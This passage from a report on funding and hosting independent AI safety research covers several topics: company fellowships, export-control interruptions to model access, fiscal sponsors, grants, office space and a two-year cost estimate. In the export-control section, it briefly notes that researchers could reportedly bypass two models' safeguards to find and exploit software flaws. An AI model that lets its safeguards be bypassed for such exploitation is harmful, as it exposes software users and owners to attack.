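None of these programmes lasts longer than six months, although Anthropic may extend some of the conceptual fellowships. None comes with a post afterwards, so they resemble the K99 phase without the R00 phase that follows it.

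OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project gives researchers more freedom. They propose their own topics and stay at their own institutions. The contribution makes up roughly a fifth of the fund, enough for about 12 projects of average size. OpenAI says the money does not influence the selection process, which the AI Security Institute had already started.

Anyone who needs only ordinary model access can get it cheaply. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscriptions for scientists. The standard version is free, and one with higher limits costs $15 a month. A subscription would help a theorist who uses Claude to check proofs.

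### Model access can disappear overnight

Even a company that owns a model may be unable to provide access to it, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The government had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

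A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government then relaxed the controls, and Bove reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A German research lead at Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence for two weeks to use Mythos, and for slightly longer to use Fable. A university researcher who depended on either model could have lost up to 19 days, about 15 per cent of a four-month fellowship. The interruption would matter much less over a five-year grant, but nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last.

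Hosts would have struggled to plan for this. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies for years that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

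Anthropic has since agreed to let the government test new models before release, which should make another sudden withdrawal less likely. But any company that promises three years of access to its latest model now has to make that promise conditional on government permission.

A lead can reduce the risk of losing access by developing methods on models that anyone can download, since nobody can easily take back a copy on their own machines. But these models lag behind the most advanced ones, so they may not show faults that the newest systems have.

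### Learning to lead and being independent

The case for starting at a company is based on the shortage of research taste that hiring managers describe. People probably develop taste by running many experiments and getting quick, honest feedback from someone experienced, and companies have the computing power and senior staff for both. Their researchers also see new problems early. For example, someone on Lindsey's team could start working on models that hide more of their reasoning before most outsiders had heard of those models.

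AI companies have turned people from varied backgrounds into leaders. Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its Residency includes Sara Price, a former data scientist who leads its Alignment Training team, and Evan Hubinger, who came from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and leads another team. Anthropic chose these success stories, and nobody has compared people who learned to lead at companies with those who learned elsewhere.

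Anthropic argues that the ability to frame a research agenda matters more as models improve, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often already have it. Through the Residency, it offers to teach them machine learning. If Anthropic is right, a physics department can train a research lead about as well as an AI company can, and the company's main contribution is technical knowledge.

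The case against companies is that they can teach someone to lead a team without giving them control over it. Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, yet the team he led did not get its compute, and a new lead would have far less influence. Safety research can also produce results that hurt the employer, such as evidence that a product is not ready for release, and the lead would be relying on the company's executives for the next quarter's processors.

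OpenAI partly accepts this argument. When it announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it said that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry and that the field needs independent teams whose ideas may not fit any one organisation's plans.

A company could partly meet the objection by promising a lead a fixed compute budget for two years, a time limit on publication reviews and six months' notice before it closed the team. It could also agree to let the lead take unpublished results that do not reveal secrets about its models. These terms would cost a company with Anthropic's resources very little money, but they would limit its freedom to move people when priorities change, which is probably why they are hard to find.

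Without them, a company lead's main protection is being able to get another job. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI and continued his alignment work there. He already had a reputation and published work that a competitor wanted. Someone leading a first project, with most of the results still inside the company, would find this much harder.

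## What can an independent researcher put together without an employer?

A research lead without a suitable employer can get much of a host's practical support from separate sources. A charity can receive the grant and run the payroll, shared offices rent out desks, and several funders give money or compute to individuals. Most of these offers last from a few months to two years, and some of what a host provides cannot be bought.

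### How fiscal sponsorship works

Many donors cannot easily pay an individual. Private foundations and donor-advised funds often give only to public charities, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. Ashgro is an American charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, receiving and managing grant money for projects that are not legal entities. In the fullest form of sponsorship, called comprehensive or Model A, the project legally becomes part of the charity and its lead becomes an employee.

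An independent researcher can apply to the nonprofit Convergence Analysis for fiscal sponsorship. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes an introductory call, then an assessment of the project's purpose and funding, with an answer promised within two weeks of the call. Convergence looks for projects that will start within six months and spend at least $100,000 a year, which the project lead has to raise.

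The funder then pays the grant to the sponsor. Convergence provides the contracts, pays the team, keeps the books and files the tax returns, while the lead does the research and recruits and manages the staff. Convergence also regularly reports how much the project has spent and how much is left. Ashgro's project leads can check their balance online. Outside AI safety, Code for Science & Society promises in *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* to provide a financial report 15 days after the end of each month and a yearly independent audit. An audit is worth asking for, because the sponsor holds all of the project's money.

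In return, sponsors take a percentage:

| Sponsor | Fee | Charged on |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Spending |
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | Revenue |
| SparkWell | 7% | Not stated |
| Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* | 15% for new comprehensive projects | Revenue |

Ashgro's rate depends on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. Educopia works outside AI safety, and its rate applies to projects that joined after June 2026. A fee on spending suits a project that might close early, since the lead pays no fee on unspent money.

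Even 15 per cent is far below the 50 or 60 per cent that many American universities add to a federal grant. But the university's rate also helps pay for buildings, while a sponsored project has to rent its own workspace.

Meridian, a research centre in Cambridge, England, offers sponsorship to people who attend its Research Accelerator Week, where they develop a project and a funding proposal. According to *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, a listing with an application deadline of 12 April 2026, participants need no university or nonprofit affiliation. The listing does not mention a fee.

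The lead runs the project day to day, but the sponsor is legally in charge of it. Superbloom is another general sponsor, and its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) gives it "complete control" over a comprehensive project, along with full legal liability. Superbloom also owns any intellectual property the project creates, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some sponsors supervise closely and restrict spending, while others leave projects alone. American charity law also restricts sponsors. Ashgro, for example, cannot support election candidates and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation.

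The payroll ends when the grant does. The lead cannot simply keep leftover money, because it belongs to a charity and must serve a charitable purpose. Moving the project to another charity means transferring the remaining money, the staff and any intellectual property. An ERC host has to let a grant holder leave with the grant, but a sponsored lead has only the exit rights in the sponsorship agreement, so it is best to settle those before signing.

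### Grants to individuals

For years, the obvious place for an independent alignment researcher to apply for funding was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000 each. The fund is now closing, and its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the managers have other work they consider more valuable. Grants to individuals were also among the unusual ones that took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

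The fund's successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which started with only about $1 million. EA Funds runs it, accepts applications from individuals at any time, and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that pools money from several donors. Its organizers expect to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds about every three months, and individuals are eligible.

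Some of the smallest and quickest grants come from Manifund, a charity that gives experienced people budgets to award as they see fit. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 of these "regrantors" gave away $2 million in 2025. An earlier grant of $7,200 paid for five weeks of a researcher's time.

A fiscal sponsor could matter more as AI company employees begin to give away their shares, since some will use donor-advised funds. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* notes that an independent researcher would have to find a sponsor before such a fund could pay them. Manifund offers to handle the payment instead.

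### Desks, compute and visiting posts

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office for AI safety researchers. Its *Hot desk* prices are £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month, with possible discounts for people who cannot afford them. But individuals can join only as visiting members, a category meant partly for people who normally work elsewhere. LISA's *Membership overview* reserves fixed desks and private offices for organisations, and LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its discretion.

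FAR.AI lets visitors use its Berkeley office, FAR.Labs, free for up to four weeks, and prices longer memberships to cover its costs. When it opened the office to applications, it said in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023) that it hosted several independent researchers but gave priority to organisations. An individual can more simply rent a dedicated desk at Mox, a shared office in San Francisco, for $800 a month. Either party can end Mox's standard monthly agreement with 30 days' notice.

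Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, comes closest to offering a whole package. Applicants to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, could ask for any combination of a grant, office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and time on private computing clusters. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight pays overheads of up to 10 per cent of direct research costs, enough to cover most AI safety sponsors' fees.

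Foresight wants projects that rely on AI "instead of large team budgets", strongly prefers people who will work from its offices, and requires grantees to publish their code and data openly. Its topics include decentralised alignment and AI insurance, but someone leading mainstream interpretability research might struggle to fit the call.

Meridian's visiting posts offer more company but no salary. They last 3 to 12 months and include workspace, light research management and visa help, according to the programme listing, *Visiting Researcher*. Accelerator Week attendees are automatically considered for a post, which could give a new lead a sponsor and a desk in the same place.

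The charities that supply these pieces also depend on short grants. Open Philanthropy (2024) gave Meridian £717,807 over three years, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a two-year grant of £640,000 for LISA's office. In early 2026, Mox was spending about $30,000 a month more than it earned and had only enough money for a few more months. By mid-March it had raised $450,000 and expected to break even by the end of the year.

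Coefficient Giving made the Meridian and LISA grants under its old name. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who has also donated to Lightcone Commons. Independent researchers therefore depend on much the same few funders as nonprofits do.

### What two people cost for two years

Suppose a lead in San Francisco wins a two-year grant and hires one assistant. The lead earns $120,000 a year, the salary used earlier for a new professor, and the assistant earns what Constellation pays an Astra fellow. They share a compute budget equal to what MATS allows one fellow. Neither gets a pay rise, and the assistant starts on the first day.

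| Item | Two-year cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lead's salary | $240,000 | Assumption |
| Assistant's salary | $201,600 | Astra stipend, $8,400 a month |
| Benefits | $132,480 | Assumption, 30% of salaries |
| Two desks | $38,400 | Mox, $800 a month each |
| Compute | $192,000 | MATS budget, $8,000 a month |
| Sponsor's fee | $56,314 | Convergence, 7% of the items above |
| **Total** | **$860,794** | |

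People account for two-thirds of the total, so the assumed salaries affect it far more than the choice of office does. The total would rise to about $1.43 million if both people had Astra's compute budget of $15,000 a month each, and fall to about $655,000 for two theorists who needed no compute.

The sponsor's fee is small by comparison. At Ashgro's highest typical rate, 10 per cent of revenue, it would be about $89,400. That is $33,000 more than Convergence would charge, a difference that would pay for about three months of the assistant's employment.

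Finding a funder is harder. The project costs nearly $36,000 a month, so a grant of $150,000, the usual maximum at the Transformative AI Fund, would last about four months. Foresight's typical maximum would last less than three. The lead would have to win about six grants of $150,000 or persuade one of the field's few large funders. A theorist working alone would need about $354,000 for two years, which would be much easier to raise.

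A new assistant professor might get a similar amount of support without winning any grant. If the university pays the same salary and benefits, it spends $312,000 over two years. Sege and colleagues found that the median start-up package among junior biomedical faculty was $350,000 for women and $889,000 for men, which would bring the total to $662,000 for women and about $1.2 million for men.

The comparison is rough because those packages are more than ten years old, may have to last longer than two years, and come from a field with expensive laboratories. The university may also expect the professor to teach or to raise part of the salary from grants. But the professor can add an R00 worth up to $249,000 a year to the university's money and still has a job after two years, whereas the independent lead needs the $861,000 just to reach a similar starting point.

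### What a grant cannot buy

When Meridian announced its first grant-writing week in 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, asked where successful applicants would work, how they would get mentorship, and who would employ them once their research ended. He thinks most researchers and projects do better inside a highly effective organisation than independently, and that funders should help to build more such organisations.

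Meridian replied that independent projects let people keep doing research while full-time jobs are scarce. It also offered successful applicants workspace in Cambridge and said it was planning longer-term mentoring. MATS runs a competing programme, but Kidd's question about jobs is fair, and Meridian did not claim to have an answer.

**Visas** are another difficulty. A comprehensive sponsor employs the lead, so in principle it could sponsor a work visa, but Convergence does not list this among its services. A paid fellowship may not help either. Manifund's *Visa fee support for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic* describes a researcher who needed $4,000 for visa costs. Anthropic could not sponsor a British visa because the fellowship did not count as employment. If a company of Anthropic's size could not sponsor the researcher, a small charity in another country is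 unlikely to. Meridian helps with British visas, and Mox was planning a fellowship that would use the American J-1 exchange visa, but both tie the researcher to a temporary programme.

**Eligibility for public grants** is only partly available through a sponsor. The British Academy accepts independent scholars for its Visiting Fellowships, but its *Visiting Fellowships 2025* rules require evidence that a host has committed to them for the whole research programme. A sponsor that holds grants but has no offices or research staff may not count as a host. American sponsors such as Ashgro and Convergence could not host an ERC grant.

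The UK's Alignment Project accepts registered nonprofits, so a sponsor might be able to apply on a lead's behalf. But a sponsor that earns 7 per cent has little reason to advance tens of thousands of pounds a month to someone else's work while it waits for the Alignment Project to pay.

A shared office may have senior colleagues nearby, but none has a duty to read a draft or point out that an experiment isn't working. An independent researcher could pay an adviser for a few hours a month, but may struggle to get the same person's attention throughout a project. The lack of sustained guidance matters most to people who have not yet developed research taste.

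The assistant also needs **a reason to join**. For the same pay, an Astra fellow gets a mentor, a research manager and a cohort of other fellows. The independent lead offers a longer contract, but no well-known institution and no prospect of a job once the grant ends. Recruiting also gets harder over time, because an assistant hired six months into the grant can expect only 18 months of work. The lead's best argument is probably the project, which can attract an assistant if the lead already has a reputation.

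### People who have tried it

Joseph Bloom had worked independently for six months when Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in 2023 to continue for another six. He released SAE Lens, a set of interpretability tools, and worked with Google DeepMind on another project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Rob Long received a $7,200 grant for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, which Long called "absolutely clutch", and founded the organisation Eleos AI a year later.

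Both moved from independent work to an organisation. Manifund chose their stories to raise money, telling donors that a few big successes justify the programme, so these cases cannot show what usually happens. Someone who spent a year alone, published nothing and took a job in another field would be much less likely to be included.

People who stay with a sponsor or a shared office also give favourable accounts. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AI Safety Info, a website that explains AI risk, credits the sponsor with "shielding us from bureaucracy" and helping to pay a global team. Dan Wilhelm, who visited Meridian in autumn 2025, recommends it especially to independent researchers and mentions help with grant writing, publication and finding collaborators. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* advertisement, which includes his comment, also says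 that visitors report achieving more there in a few months than in a year on their own.

### The case for a short trial

A lead without an employer who wins a grant at the first attempt could plausibly start within six months, whereas an ERC Starting Grant in the 2027 round takes about 14 months from the application deadline to the signed agreement. Convergence decides within two weeks of a call, Foresight takes about three months to review proposals, and Mox rents desks by the month.

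But many leads will not win funding at the first attempt. Participants in Meridian's first week submitted eight proposals to Open Philanthropy in April 2025. By July, two had succeeded, three had failed, two were still waiting and the outcome of one was unknown, according to the question *What percentage of Meridian Visiting Researcher Programs full proposals* on the prediction site Manifold.

The lead also has more say over the work than most employees do, because no department assigns teaching and no executive can move the assistant to another team. The sponsor keeps its legal powers but has little reason to care which alignment idea the lead pursues. Funders have more influence than the sponsor. A lead who needs six grants has to please several funders, and a four-month grant leaves little time for a risky project before the next application is due.

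A trial of one or two years therefore makes most sense for someone who already has a clear project, needs few staff, and has the right to live where they want to work. It is a cheap way to find out whether that person can lead. Six months of Bloom's time cost less than one month of the two-person project above.

But the trial should include time to find the next job. A lead with a two-year grant who wants to move straight on to an ERC grant would have to apply by about the tenth month, with a signed letter from a host institution.
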